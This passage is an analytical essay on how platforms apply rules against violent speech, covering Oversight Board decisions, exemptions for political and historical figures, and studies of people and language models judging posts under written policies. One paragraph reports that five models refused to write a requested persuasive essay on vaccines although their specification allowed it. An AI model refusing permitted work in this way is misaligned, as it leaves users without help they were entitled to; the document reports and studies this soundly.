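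The Oversight Board's *Political Korean Poem* (2024) likens another mistaken removal under the hate speech policy to the Russian case. Board members can also disagree about a speaker's attitude even when they see the whole post. In the Oversight Board's *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2023), Meta had removed footage partly because of its hashtags, many of which were about firearms. Every member would have kept the video up behind a warning screen if it had no hashtags, but only a majority supported doing so with the hashtags included.

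### A temporary rule for Ukraine

In March 2022, Meta tried writing the context into the rule by telling moderators to temporarily allow calls for violence against the Russian soldiers invading Ukraine and against Russian leaders, The Verge reported, citing Reuters. Within days, Meta's Nick Clegg narrowed the allowance in a memo to staff. The allowance did not cover Russians in general, no longer covered calls to kill a head of state, and applied only to people posting from Ukraine.

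The resulting rule was limited by place, target and time, and applying each limit required a fact that can't be found in the words alone. Meta permitted "Death to the invaders" from a user in Kyiv but not from one in Riga, even though the user in Riga might have been a refugee who had left Kyiv the week before. Meta also permitted the phrase about soldiers who were fighting but not about prisoners of war, and a soldier can be taken prisoner within hours.

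Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice on the war and then withdrew the request, citing "ongoing safety and security concerns", according to The Verge. In the Khamenei case, Meta told the board that public criticism of the allowance had made it more hesitant to permit a phrase for everyone, and that it now preferred to restore posts one at a time. Newsworthiness allowances are rare, though, and the board thought that Iranians had used the slogan many thousands of times in a few months.

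### Removals by software

In the summer of 2017, YouTube introduced machine-learning software to find extremist videos. The software took down thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria, including footage that human rights groups were collecting as evidence of war crimes. YouTube restored many of the videos after the groups complained. A propaganda film and a witness's recording can show the same explosion and armed men but differ in who published them and why.

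That software is long out of date, but similar mistakes still happen. In 2023 Meta's classifier determined with high confidence that an Instagram video of casualties at a hospital in Gaza broke the rule against visible internal organs. The Oversight Board found that Meta later couldn't confirm this. The Board added that, because the caption blamed the Israeli army and tagged human rights organizations, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen even if organs had been visible.

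Two more Instagram videos, posted in February 2026, showed bodies in a Tehran hospital and in morgues in Mashhad after Iran's crackdown on protesters. Both captions warned viewers about the images, and one user said the aim was to help families find their dead. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran*, published in September 2026, reports that Meta removed both videos and restored them only after the board asked. In *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026), Meta acknowledges four other errors, including the removal of a Ukrainian news video about a soldier who had crawled for five days to escape captivity. The written policy already allowed for raising awareness, and the posts contained most of the information a moderator needed. Better models could well prevent many such errors, which isn't true of the Khamenei case.

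Filtering by keyword is cruder. In December 2024 prosecutors charged Luigi Mangione with murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and many people online praised him. In March 2025 moderators of a Reddit forum about pop culture found that an automated filter was holding back comments containing "Luigi" as potentially violent, even when they were about the Nintendo character. A filter like this holds back harmless questions about a video game and misses praise for the killing that doesn't use the name, such as "our hero in the green cap".

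Meta had a similar rule for "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", when users applied it to people Meta had designated as dangerous. The Oversight Board called this approach overbroad because the word has several meanings, many of which don't convey approval.

### After the killing of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at an event at Utah Valley University, and videos of the shooting spread almost immediately. Meta put a warning label on them and limited them to adults, Reddit began removing them, and YouTube took down some that lacked context, according to Fox Business' *Social media giants scramble to control Charlie Kirk assassination videos*. Platforms generally also said they removed videos if the poster was glorifying the killing, as the Daily Herald's *Widespread availability of graphic Charlie Kirk shooting video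 shows content moderation challenges* reports. A platform could therefore allow footage on one account and remove the same footage from another.

Five days after Charlie Kirk's assassination, Congressman Clay Higgins wrote to social media executives urging them to immediately remove all posts and accounts that celebrated it. His request defined what to remove purely by category. In November he wrote again to ask how the companies were deciding which posts justified a ban (*Higgins Requests Additional Details on Big Tech's Response to Charlie Kirk's Assassination* (2025), from his office).

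The companies had reason to find that difficult. Karen Attiah, a Washington Post columnist, said that the paper had fired her over posts that showed little sympathy for Kirk. According to Fortune (2025), she replied that declining to perform grief "was not the same as endorsing violence". She is right that the two differ, but a reader who expects mourning may take its absence as approval. TikTok uses a more concrete test, banning claims that a victim "deserved it", Fox News reported. That phrase is easy to find, but people also say it when a homeowner shoots a burglar.

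Meta's written rules don't fit the case well. Kirk was the only person hit, so the shooting didn't meet the three-casualty threshold, and praise for it would break the glorification rule only if Meta had designated the attack or the gunman on other grounds. The rule against sadistic remarks could cover a gleeful comment under the video but not a gleeful post without a picture.

The time since the event also made a difference. Australia's online safety regulator blocked the footage there, but a review board lifted the block after X appealed. People had compared the footage with the film of President Kennedy's assassination. People Daily's *Elon Musk's X wins appeal to lift block* quotes one reply, that the public saw the Kennedy film years later, "once emotions around the matter had subsided". On that view, the verdict on the same footage should change over time, but nobody has specified how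 many years that takes.

### The case for broad rules

Most of these cases are complaints about removing too much. The Oversight Board also hears appeals against posts left up, but someone frightened off the platform by a threat is less likely to file one, so the published decisions may understate the harm from narrow rules.

Facebook once had such a rule. Its internal guidelines, leaked in 2017, treated violent language as mostly not credible until it was specific enough to suggest a plot, according to IBTimes UK's *Facebook leak*. Remarks such as "I hope someone kills you" could stay up. The rule allowed many angry remarks that were not real threats, but it left the people targeted to judge who was serious.

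The argument for breadth can be put as a calculation. Let $q$ be the chance that leaving a post up leads to an attack, $H$ the harm an attack would do, and $c$ the harm of removing a post that should have stayed. Removing the post is better when, roughly,

$$qH > c.$$

If an attack is a million times as bad as a wrong removal, a chance of attack above one in a million is enough to justify removal. This argument is strong because $H$ is enormous and a moderator can't rule out such small chances. But nobody can measure them either, and with $H$ large enough, the formula would justify removing almost any post that mentions a weapon. The harm of a wrong removal, $c$, also varies by post. It was small for most insults and much larger for Iranian women organizing a protest that week.

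Meta once banned all praise of dangerous groups, then narrowed the rule. In an internal memo quoted by The Intercept (2023), it acknowledged that this "catch-all" ban had helped it remove any praise of such groups but "also removes social and political discourse". Meta then separated mere references to a group from glorification. It kept removing posts by default when their intent was unclear, so a person who quotes a militant without comment still risks being misunderstood and having the post removed.

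The better reason for broad rules is that platforms can apply them quickly. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook said it was removing praise for the crime as soon as it became aware of such posts. The man who murdered ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 wrote that the Christchurch gunman had inspired him. PolitiFact reports that Meta designated the Buffalo shooting a terrorist attack, which let moderators remove praise for it without estimating each admirer's influence. Such a designation forbids a broad range of posts but covers only one event, and a platform can make it within hours. It is much easier to defend than a permanent ban on a phrase, but moderators still need to read the captions on posts about the attack to avoid removing those by reporters and survivors.

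## Cases from exemptions for political and historical figures

The phrase "exempt political and historical figures" combines exemptions that have little in common. Suppose three posts break a platform's rules about violence. A serving minister writes that soldiers should shoot looters on sight. A student posts a painting of Napoleon at Austerlitz with the caption "His most beautiful slaughter." A shopkeeper posts a video of policemen beating a man to death.

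A platform might keep the minister's post because of who is speaking, and the student's because of who is in the picture. The shopkeeper's film may be the post the public most needs to see, but it shows no political or historical figures, so a platform would have to keep it because of what it records.

The moderator needs different facts in each case. For the minister, it needs to know whether the account is genuine and whether its owner is in office. A list of office-holders helps only in this case. For the painting, somebody has to recognize Napoleon and decide whether he counts as historical. For the film, it matters whether newspapers are free to report the killing and whether the images could set off more violence.

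### A president's posts

In late May 2020, during protests for racial justice, President Trump posted "when the looting starts, the shooting starts" on Twitter and Facebook. Twitter put the post behind a notice saying it broke the rule against glorifying violence but that the public might have an interest in seeing it. Facebook left it up without a notice. Mark Zuckerberg said the company read it as a warning that the government might use force, which people would need to know about. Users could still read the post on both sites, but only Twitter had found a violation and made an exception for it.

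On 6 January 2021, while rioters were inside the US Capitol, Trump posted a video in which he told them to go home and added "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed it 80 minutes later for praising people engaged in violence. It removed a second post, which included the phrase "great patriots", after eight minutes and blocked Trump from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely". Twitter banned him permanently on 8 January.

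The Oversight Board's *Former President Trump's suspension*, published in May 2021, upheld the suspension but criticized Facebook for making it indefinite. Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a set time or disable it permanently. Its published rules didn't mention indefinite suspensions, and it gave no criteria for lifting this one. The board refused to choose a penalty itself and gave Facebook six months to do so. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The gap in Facebook's rules resembles the missing date in the covid request, but it affects the penalty rather than the verdict.

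Facebook told the board that it had never applied its newsworthiness allowance to Trump's posts and had never had a more permissive general rule for political leaders. But it gave some high-profile accounts an extra internal review before it acted on a violation. Reviewers or software had also marked 20 of Trump's posts as violations, but Facebook later decided they were not. The board noted that different processes can produce different results under the same rules. Someone who read only Facebook's policy would have found no exemption for presidents and might have misjudged how the platform treated them.

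### More latitude for leaders, or less

The usual argument for not removing a leader's posts is that the audience benefits from seeing them. Voters, for example, have more use for a president's worst remarks than for a stranger's. The Oversight Board says that political figures have no greater right to free expression than anybody else, but that silencing them can leave other people less informed.

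The board also gives the argument for treating leaders more strictly. People trust a head of state, so the same words carry more force. Followers may also infer that they won't be punished, since the person urging them on controls the police. If a president writes that somebody ought to teach the journalists a lesson, a journalist may get beaten, whereas the same post from a private citizen would probably have no effect.

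Both arguments are sound, and both rest on the speaker's power, which makes the post worth reading but also dangerous. Knowing that the speaker holds office therefore doesn't settle whether the post should stay up. The board concluded that the same rules should apply to everyone, that influence matters more than office, and that preventing imminent harm takes priority over newsworthiness.

Facebook and the board both estimated the harm using the Rabat Plan of Action, a test that experts developed with UN support for deciding when speech amounts to incitement. It has six factors: the political context, the speaker's status, intent, the content and form of the words, their reach, and how likely and imminent the harm is. A moderation system can read the words and count the followers, and it may be able to look up the speaker's status. Political context, intent, and the likelihood and imminence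 of harm depend on events outside the post, and even the board said it could not reach a firm conclusion about intent.

Follower counts also don't fully measure influence. A militia commander whose 4,000 followers are mostly armed may be more dangerous than a singer with 40 million followers.

### Newsworthiness and Hun Sen

Meta's newsworthiness allowance lets a post stay up although it breaks a rule, if its value to the public outweighs the risk of harm. Meta considers whether the post warns of an imminent threat or gives voice to a view in a current political debate, and it takes account of elections, wars and press freedom in the country. It doesn't presume that a post is newsworthy because a politician wrote it. If $V$ is the public value and $R$ the risk of harm, Meta keeps the post when

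$$V > R.$$

Neither quantity has a unit, so the formula records only what Meta's staff have to compare.

Meta had to weigh public interest against the risk of harm for a speech that Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, streamed on Facebook on 9 January 2023. He spoke for an hour and 41 minutes at the opening of a road project. He told opponents who had accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the "legal system" and "a bat", and spoke of sending gangsters to their homes. About 22 minutes later, he said that his party didn't encourage people to use force. The video got about 600,000 views.

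The Oversight Board's *Cambodian prime minister* (2023) describes how the decision changed as Meta escalated the case. Three users reported the video, and Meta's software closed their reports without human review. When the users appealed, two human reviewers found no violation. Meta's policy and regional experts then found that the speech did break the rule against threats, but kept it up as newsworthy.

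Meta reasoned, much as Zuckerberg had in 2020, that Cambodians had an interest in hearing that their government might attack people, especially since, by Meta's account, local media had not reported the threats. It also considered that most of the speech was about ordinary politics, that an election was coming, and that the threats were "non-specific" and violence did not appear imminent.

The board overturned the decision. It pointed out that Hun Sen's government had closed most of the independent press, so under Meta's reasoning he benefited from having closed it. In the formula, closing newspapers raises $V$ because people have fewer other ways to learn of a threat, and it raises $R$ because a threat frightens people more when nobody can safely answer it. Meta gave more weight to the first effect and the board to the second. The board also noted that Hun Sen had named at least one opponent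 and that Human Rights Watch had linked several attacks directly to the speech.

One weak part of the board's argument is its claim that some journalist will report incitement if the public has enough interest in hearing it. The same decision quotes a UN expert's finding that the country had "virtually no free media outlets", and the government had shut down the local outlet that reported the threats. A better argument is that the video was on the prime minister's own page and so delivered the threat to its targets. A report about the speech could have warned people without doing that.

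Even the meaning of the threat's words depended on outside facts. Meta generally doesn't treat a threat to sue or prosecute as a threat of violence, because it can't judge whether a government's legal action is improper. The board agreed that this might be right for such a threat on its own. But in Cambodia, the ruling party controlled the courts and people it prosecuted were later attacked, so the board treated "legal system" as part of the threat. The same sentence could be harmless from a prime minister in a country with independent courts.

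Meta removed the video, as it announced in *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister*. It rejected the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's account for six months because the situation did not meet its criteria for a "crisis designation", according to VOA Khmer's *Meta’s Decision on Hun Sen Skewered as ‘Failure’ to Deter Violence*. Hun Sen had left office by then. The board had also asked Meta not to allow posts that directly incite violence on the basis of newsworthiness. Radio Free Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board’s advice to suspend Hun Sen’s Facebook account* reports that Meta was still assessing whether that was feasible. Under such a rule, moderators would not have to weigh newsworthiness in the worst cases, but someone would still have to decide what counts as direct incitement.

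### Candidates in Florida

An exemption for political figures can be precise. A 2021 Florida law forbids large platforms from banning a candidate for office for more than 14 days. The protection begins on the day the candidate formally qualifies for the ballot and ends on election day, or earlier if the candidate drops out. It covers only people the platform knows are candidates. Platforms must give candidates a way to identify themselves and can check their claims on election officials' websites.

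The Florida law's exemption is about as clear as an exemption gets, because it specifies exactly when a program should stop applying it. By comparison, when the Oversight Board asked Facebook what it meant by "political leader", the company included people running for office and said that those who lost still counted for "a short period of time after the election".

Florida's rule is clear, but it isn't a good one. A candidate who has qualified to run for county office can threaten neighbors until election day without losing their account for more than two weeks, while a president who isn't on a Florida ballot gets no protection. Another clause restricts how platforms rank posts "by or about" a candidate, so it protects a stranger's abuse of the candidate as well as the candidate's own speech.

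A federal judge blocked the law in June 2021, the day before it was due to take effect, and an appeals court kept most of it blocked in 2022, including the rule on banning candidates. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's ruling because the lower courts had not examined the law's full range of applications. It sent the case back without deciding whether the candidate rule is constitutional.

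### A quotation that Goebbels never said

Historical figures' words are usually posted by someone else. In October 2020 a Facebook user shared a quotation, attributed to Joseph Goebbels, to the effect that arguments should appeal to emotion and that truth doesn't matter. The user meant it as a comment on Trump's presidency. Facebook removed the post, although its own "memory" feature had prompted the user to repost it from two years before.

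Facebook's moderators applied a clear but unpublished rule. Goebbels was on the company's confidential list of dangerous individuals. According to the Oversight Board's *Nazi quote* (2021), Facebook treated any quotation attributed to a listed person as support for that person unless the post made a different purpose explicit. The rule applied even if the attribution was false, as it was in this case.

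The user's friends had understood the comparison and said so in the comments, but Facebook's moderators judged the post alone. The board also listed the content of the quotation, the user's location and the election campaign then under way as clues. Facebook had nearly all of this information but didn't let the people making the decision use it. That problem is easier to solve than the one posed by the bare photograph and sentence of the bombing victim, where the post contained no clues.

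A blanket exemption for historical figures would have allowed this post, but for the wrong reason. It would also have allowed a neo-Nazi to post "Goebbels was right", because Goebbels is a historical figure no matter who quotes him. The decision should depend on the user's attitude to the quotation, which can't be inferred from the figure's fame.

A disclaimer doesn't always prevent removal. The Oversight Board's *Goebbels Quote* (2023) covers four users who posted a different line attributed to Goebbels, about repeating a lie until it becomes the truth. Each added a caption about present-day politics and false information. Meta removed all four posts, although its rule allows condemnation, and restored them only when the board asked. The rule was adequate, but Meta misapplied it. The board called comparisons with notorious figures a common form of political argument.

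### The guidance that Facebook lost

Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), has been in a Turkish prison since 1999. Facebook listed both him and the PKK as dangerous. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted his picture and urged people to discuss his solitary confinement, including through protests, reading groups and memes. The post didn't mention the PKK or call for his release. Software flagged it, a moderator removed it as support for a terrorist, and a second moderator agreed.

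The Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* reports that Facebook already had an exception for this. In 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's treatment, the company wrote guidance that allowed users to discuss the prison conditions of people on the list. It moved to a new review system in 2018 and did not transfer the guidance. For three years the guidance remained in a training annex where moderators were unlikely to find it, and the moderator in this case had no access to it. Facebook noticed the error only while preparing its explanation for the board.

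Facebook had already written an exception that covered this post, but the exception was missing from the instructions that moderators used. The failure therefore didn't come from vague wording. Users couldn't point out the mistake because Facebook had never published the guidance. Facebook told the board that it was "not technically feasible" to work out how many posts it had removed while the guidance was missing.

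The board also worried that the wrong removals from those three years could have become training examples for classifiers, which might keep removing such posts after Facebook had restored the guidance for its human staff. It advised Facebook to exclude those errors from its training data where necessary, which is hard if nobody can say which removals were errors. Policy-as-prompt would avoid the retraining, but a paragraph omitted from the prompt would affect every verdict until someone noticed.

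### History lessons

In June 2019 YouTube banned videos that promote Nazi ideology. Within hours it had removed history teachers' material, including the channel of Scott Allsopp, who taught at an international school in Romania and had uploaded hundreds of clips for his students. YouTube later restored the channel.

The policy allowed videos that condemn or expose hatred, so YouTube did not intend to ban lessons about Hitler. But archive film of a Nazi rally contains no condemnation. A teacher may upload it without commentary because they discuss it in class, and an admirer may upload the same file.

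The teacher needs an exemption based on the purpose of the upload, which Hitler's presence in the film doesn't establish. The rest of the channel is better evidence, since an admirer of Hitler is unlikely to have posted the rally among videos on the Norman Conquest and the Cold War. A system that judges one video at a time can't use this evidence. Someone could also build a respectable-looking channel as cover, although most people who want to post a Hitler speech probably wouldn't make that effort.

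### When does a person become historical?

OpenAI had to answer this question in October 2025. Its Sora app, released on 30 September, generated realistic videos from written descriptions. Living people could decide whether others could use their likeness, but the company allowed celebrity likenesses "so long as the figure is no longer alive", according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review. Users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Kurt Cobain.

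Families soon objected, including Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, who asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. OpenAI replied that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that representatives of public figures who were "recently deceased" could ask it to block their likeness. OpenAI did not define "recently", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025).

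About a week later, OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968. Fortune (2025) reported that users had shown him stealing from a grocery store and saying racist things, and that his daughter Bernice had called the uses of his image "demeaning, disjointed". In a joint statement with his estate, OpenAI said it was strengthening its guardrails for historical figures. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) adds that in California a public figure's heirs control the rights to the person's likeness for 70 years after death. The table applies this term as one possible cutoff, alongside two simpler ones, as of October 2025.

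| Person | Years since death | Historical if dead | Historical after 10 years | Historical after 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking | 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Robin Williams | 11 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Martin Luther King Jr. | 57 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joseph Goebbels | 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A cutoff based on years since death can't explain why OpenAI blocked King in particular, because any cutoff long enough to protect him would also protect Williams, Diana and Cobain, who died later. King differed because his estate had objected, and OpenAI then said that estates should have the final say. An objection is easier to check than whether somebody is historical, because the company can keep a list of names. But this rule favors dead people whose heirs are organized. Somebody whose family died out or never heard of Sora would remain available for any use, however recently they died.

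The last version of Sora's rules, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026), says that the company takes measures to block public figures except through a feature that requires their consent. It is unclear whether "public figures" includes the dead. If it does, the rule blocks all of them, including King and Napoleon, because they can't consent; otherwise the rule doesn't cover them.

OpenAI never had to settle which it meant, because it closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026. Developers' access was set to end on 24 September, according to *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, so Sora has no current rule. The company's newer image generator faces a similar problem. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports tests for "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", but groups them with religious satire and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Between 1.5 and 1.7 percent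 of the deliberately difficult prompts in that category produced an image that the system should have blocked. The results don't separate living people from dead ones, so they don't show how the system treats a request for King.

### Checking the conditions in time

A system can apply an exemption only if it can tell, when it gives the verdict, whether the conditions hold. The exemptions differ greatly in how well a system can do this.

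| Exemption | What decides it | Can the system check it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving official | Whose account it is, and the dates in office | Yes, with verified accounts and a current list |
| Florida candidate | Date of qualifying, and whether the race is over | Yes, from election officials' websites |
| Newsworthy post | Public value against risk of harm | No, people have to weigh it |
| Quotation from a listed figure | The user's attitude | Often, if the system reads the caption and comments |
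| Discussion of a prisoner's treatment | What the post proposes | Usually, if the guidance is in the instructions |
| Archive film for teaching | Why the user uploaded it | Sometimes, from the rest of the channel |
| Dead public figure | Death, and any objection by the estate | Yes, with a list of names |
| "Historical figure" | Nothing, until someone writes a test | No |

The exemptions that are easiest to apply depend on a register or a list, but their conditions are the least informative about the post. Meta could not tell from Hun Sen's position as prime minister whether his speech was a useful warning or a threat that would get people hurt. A candidate's filing date would be equally unhelpful in judging a post.

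The easily checked facts can still help if they determine who reviews a post instead of whether it stays up. After the Hun Sen case, the Oversight Board advised Meta to send possible threats by heads of state and senior officials straight to human reviewers. Meta had the facts it needed to do this in January 2023, because the video was on the prime minister's official page, which had about 14 million followers, when the software closed the users' reports.

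## Experiments in which people and models apply the same written rule

To find out whether a rule is faulty or was misread, researchers can give several readers the same rule and posts, then count how often their verdicts differ. A difference means that either the rule allows more than one reading or someone misread it. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because readers can make the same mistake.

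### People with the same guideline

To build their test set of 4,000 Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues had two of the paper's authors judge every post separately under Bluesky's labels, and a third settled the disputes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck. If $p_o$ is the share of posts on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given how often each of them flags a post, then

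$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Correcting for chance matters in moderation because most posts break no rule. Suppose two moderators each flag 10 posts out of 100. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 82 posts. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is only 0.44, and they flagged only five posts in common.

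Agreement among the Bluesky annotators was high, at 0.81, but they were colleagues on one project, and a thousand of the posts came from verified organizations such as newspapers and universities and broke no rules. Agreement was much lower on hard posts. When two models had read Bluesky's full policy and still reached different verdicts, two of the authors judged which verdict was better, and their kappa was 0.27. If one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two authors preferred the same verdict only 40 percent of the time.

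Whether low agreement is a problem depends on what the annotators were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways to collect labels. A descriptive task asks annotators for their own opinions, so disagreement is part of the result. A prescriptive task asks them to apply one interpretation, set out in a guideline, so disagreement means that an annotator made an error or the guideline has a gap. In the paper's experiment on hate speech, annotators with a detailed guideline agreed far more than annotators who gave their own views. A request to moderate a broad category, such as "Remove posts that glorify violence", mixes the two tasks. It is worded as a rule, but without a definition, annotators have to rely on their own opinions about what "glorify" means.

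Working moderators also overrule each other. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million actions in the public logs of 24 Reddit communities. In about one case in seven, different moderators had taken opposite actions on the same comment. Almost half of these disputes involved a bot, typically one that removed a comment that a person then restored. When two people disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Trolling, which depends on what the user intended, made up about 10 percent of the disputed cases but only 5 percent of the others. Language models did worse on the disputed comments.

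These logs are not a controlled experiment. A comment that only one moderator looked at counts as undisputed, so two moderators who both reviewed every comment might disagree more often than one time in seven. But most of the communities discuss politics or other controversial subjects, and a gardening forum might have fewer disputes.

People sometimes disagree about what a platform ought to do, rather than about how to read its rules. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva et al., 2023) reports a study in which 2,564 Americans saw hypothetical posts that denied the Holocaust, climate change or an election result, or that opposed vaccination. Respondents chose whether to remove each post and whether to penalize the account. Most wanted the posts removed, especially when the harm was severe or the user had done it before, but Republicans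 were consistently less willing than Democrats or independents. Respondents had no policy to interpret, so their disagreement was about what a platform ought to do, as it was for some of the students who debated the Goebbels post.

### Five models and 56 rules

A study by He and colleagues used a panel of five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families as the readers. The researchers adapted 56 rules, such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", from the principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. They took 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot, and asked the models whether the chatbot's reply complied with a given rule. The rules govern chatbot replies rather than posts, but the models, like moderators, had to compare a text with a rule and give a verdict.

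The study measured disagreement by entropy. If $P(y)$ is the share of the panel that gives verdict $y$, the entropy for one conversation is

$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 P(y).$$

For a yes-or-no verdict, the entropy is 0 when the panel is unanimous, 0.72 when it splits four to one, and 0.97 when it splits three to two.

He et al. first tried all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of these conversations. For the rule that a reply should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85 percent. These figures include conversations with only one dissenter, so they don't mean that the panel was usually close to evenly divided.

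The models also differed in how they interpreted the rules. He and colleagues had each model judge the same replies under a narrow interpretation and a broad one, then checked which result matched its verdict without that instruction. All five models favored broad interpretations on average, but most favored narrow ones for the rule against toxicity, racism and sexism. How a model interprets one rule therefore may not predict how it will interpret another.

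The study borrowed one remedy from judges, who interpret statutes using maxims called canons, such as the canon that a matter the text doesn't cover is left uncovered. It turned ten canons, plus the general narrow and broad approaches, into 12 instructions. On the five rules that had divided the panel most, giving every model the same instruction usually reduced entropy, and disagreement was at or near its highest with no instruction. No canon worked best for every rule. Many helped with a rule about avoiding assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

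The researchers tested the other remedy, rewriting the rules, with a single Qwen model that played 12 interpreters by following each of the 12 instructions in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected those that lowered the entropy. For each of the five rules they rewrote, average entropy fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to below 0.10. These results show that one model became less sensitive to its instructions, which isn't quite the same as five different models coming to agree.

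One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version required only that replies not promote or condone them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, likely because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A strict reader could fail a pancake recipe under the old wording for not opposing torture, but everyone would pass it under the new one. The rewrite settled how to judge a reply that doesn't mention the subject, which the covid request had also left unclear.

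The rewrite also removed a duty, so a reply that describes torture with complete indifference might break the original rule but comply with the new one. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning for the selected versions. But He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can change a rule, and that consistent verdicts may not be the ones its author intended. For example, a platform could get an entropy of zero by replacing "glorifies violence" with "contains the word *kill*", but the new rule would prohibit different content.

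### Three judges of one specification

OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters and wants it to have no moral lesson. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then received the whole Model Spec and judged whether responses from OpenAI's models complied with it.

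Over 5,000 responses, the three pairs of judges agreed 68, 72 and 77 percent of the time. That sounds respectable, but the judges flagged 40 percent of responses on average, and judges who flagged that many at random would agree 52 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two readers, was therefore

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42,$$

which is about the same as for the two moderators who shared five flags out of ten.

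One of the disputed responses helped a parent plan a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. o3 rated the response compliant because nothing in it was false. Claude rated it a violation of the factual accuracy principle because it left out two well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations, not from overlooked text. Because they had designed the requests to be difficult, the agreement figure of 0.42 isn't an estimate of how well models would agree on ordinary traffic.

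The researchers also looked for faults in the specification itself. They collected responses to each request from five OpenAI models and counted the requests on which "all models fail", meaning that the judges' majority verdict on every response was non-compliant or ambiguous. This happened for 1.1 percent of random requests and up to 9.7 percent of requests where the five models had responded very differently. The reasoning is that if five very different responses all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable response.

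This is a sensible way to find passages that deserve a second look, but it can't show that a passage is contradictory, because a sixth response might pass even if five fail. The count also depends heavily on the judges. If one judge's objection is enough, the figure rises from 9.7 to 49.4 percent.

Zhang and colleagues' own examples show why somebody has to read the cases. In one, the specification's rules do seem to conflict. The user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses, so helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to "assume best intentions". In another, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification no topic is off limits and models should be able to present any point of view. If the judges read those passages correctly, an acceptable response existed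 and the models failed to give it.

### What a longer policy adds

When readers disagree about a short rule, the obvious response is to write a longer one. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Deep Policy Research, a system that starts from a one-sentence definition of a category, searches the web for relevant rules, and organizes them into a policy. The same small model then moderated content using either the one-sentence definition or the full policy.

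Wu and colleagues scored the results by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really are violations) with recall (the share of violations that the model flags). On a public set of posts that OpenAI released in 2022, the longer policy raised the average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for a Llama model and from 0.810 to 0.831 for a Qwen model. They describe an improvement in every category, but two of the ten scores fell slightly. For violence, the Llama model's score rose from 0.658 to 0.717, while the Qwen model's score, which was already higher, barely changed.

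A second test used advertisements and a policy that human experts had written for an advertising business. Wu and colleagues replaced one section of that policy at a time and left the rest unchanged. The table gives the F1 scores from single runs.

| Section replaced | One sentence | Drafted from the web | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exploitative content | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
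| Offensive content | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Financial claims | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The web draft was nearly as good as the experts' text on exploitative content, where public guidance covers much of the same material. It was far worse on financial claims, which depend on the company's own compliance language and disclaimer requirements. No reader can work these out if they exist only in the company's files. When the researchers condensed the web draft into a shorter set of rules, the average score hardly changed.

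Majumdar and colleagues compared 242 words of label descriptions with Bluesky's full policy of 3,014 words. Adding about 1,200 words on what each label covers and exempts was useful, but a further 1,574 words of general principles made the models flag slightly more posts. Two of the best open models never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules when they explained their verdicts. However, the random sample contained only about 27 violations, so one or two posts could account for a small difference in score.

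Models given the same full policy still emphasized different parts of it. In disputes over whether a post was rude or safe, one model more often cited the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions. Some models could hardly use the policy. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts using its own list and 0.24 using Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built from reached 0.44 with the same policy.

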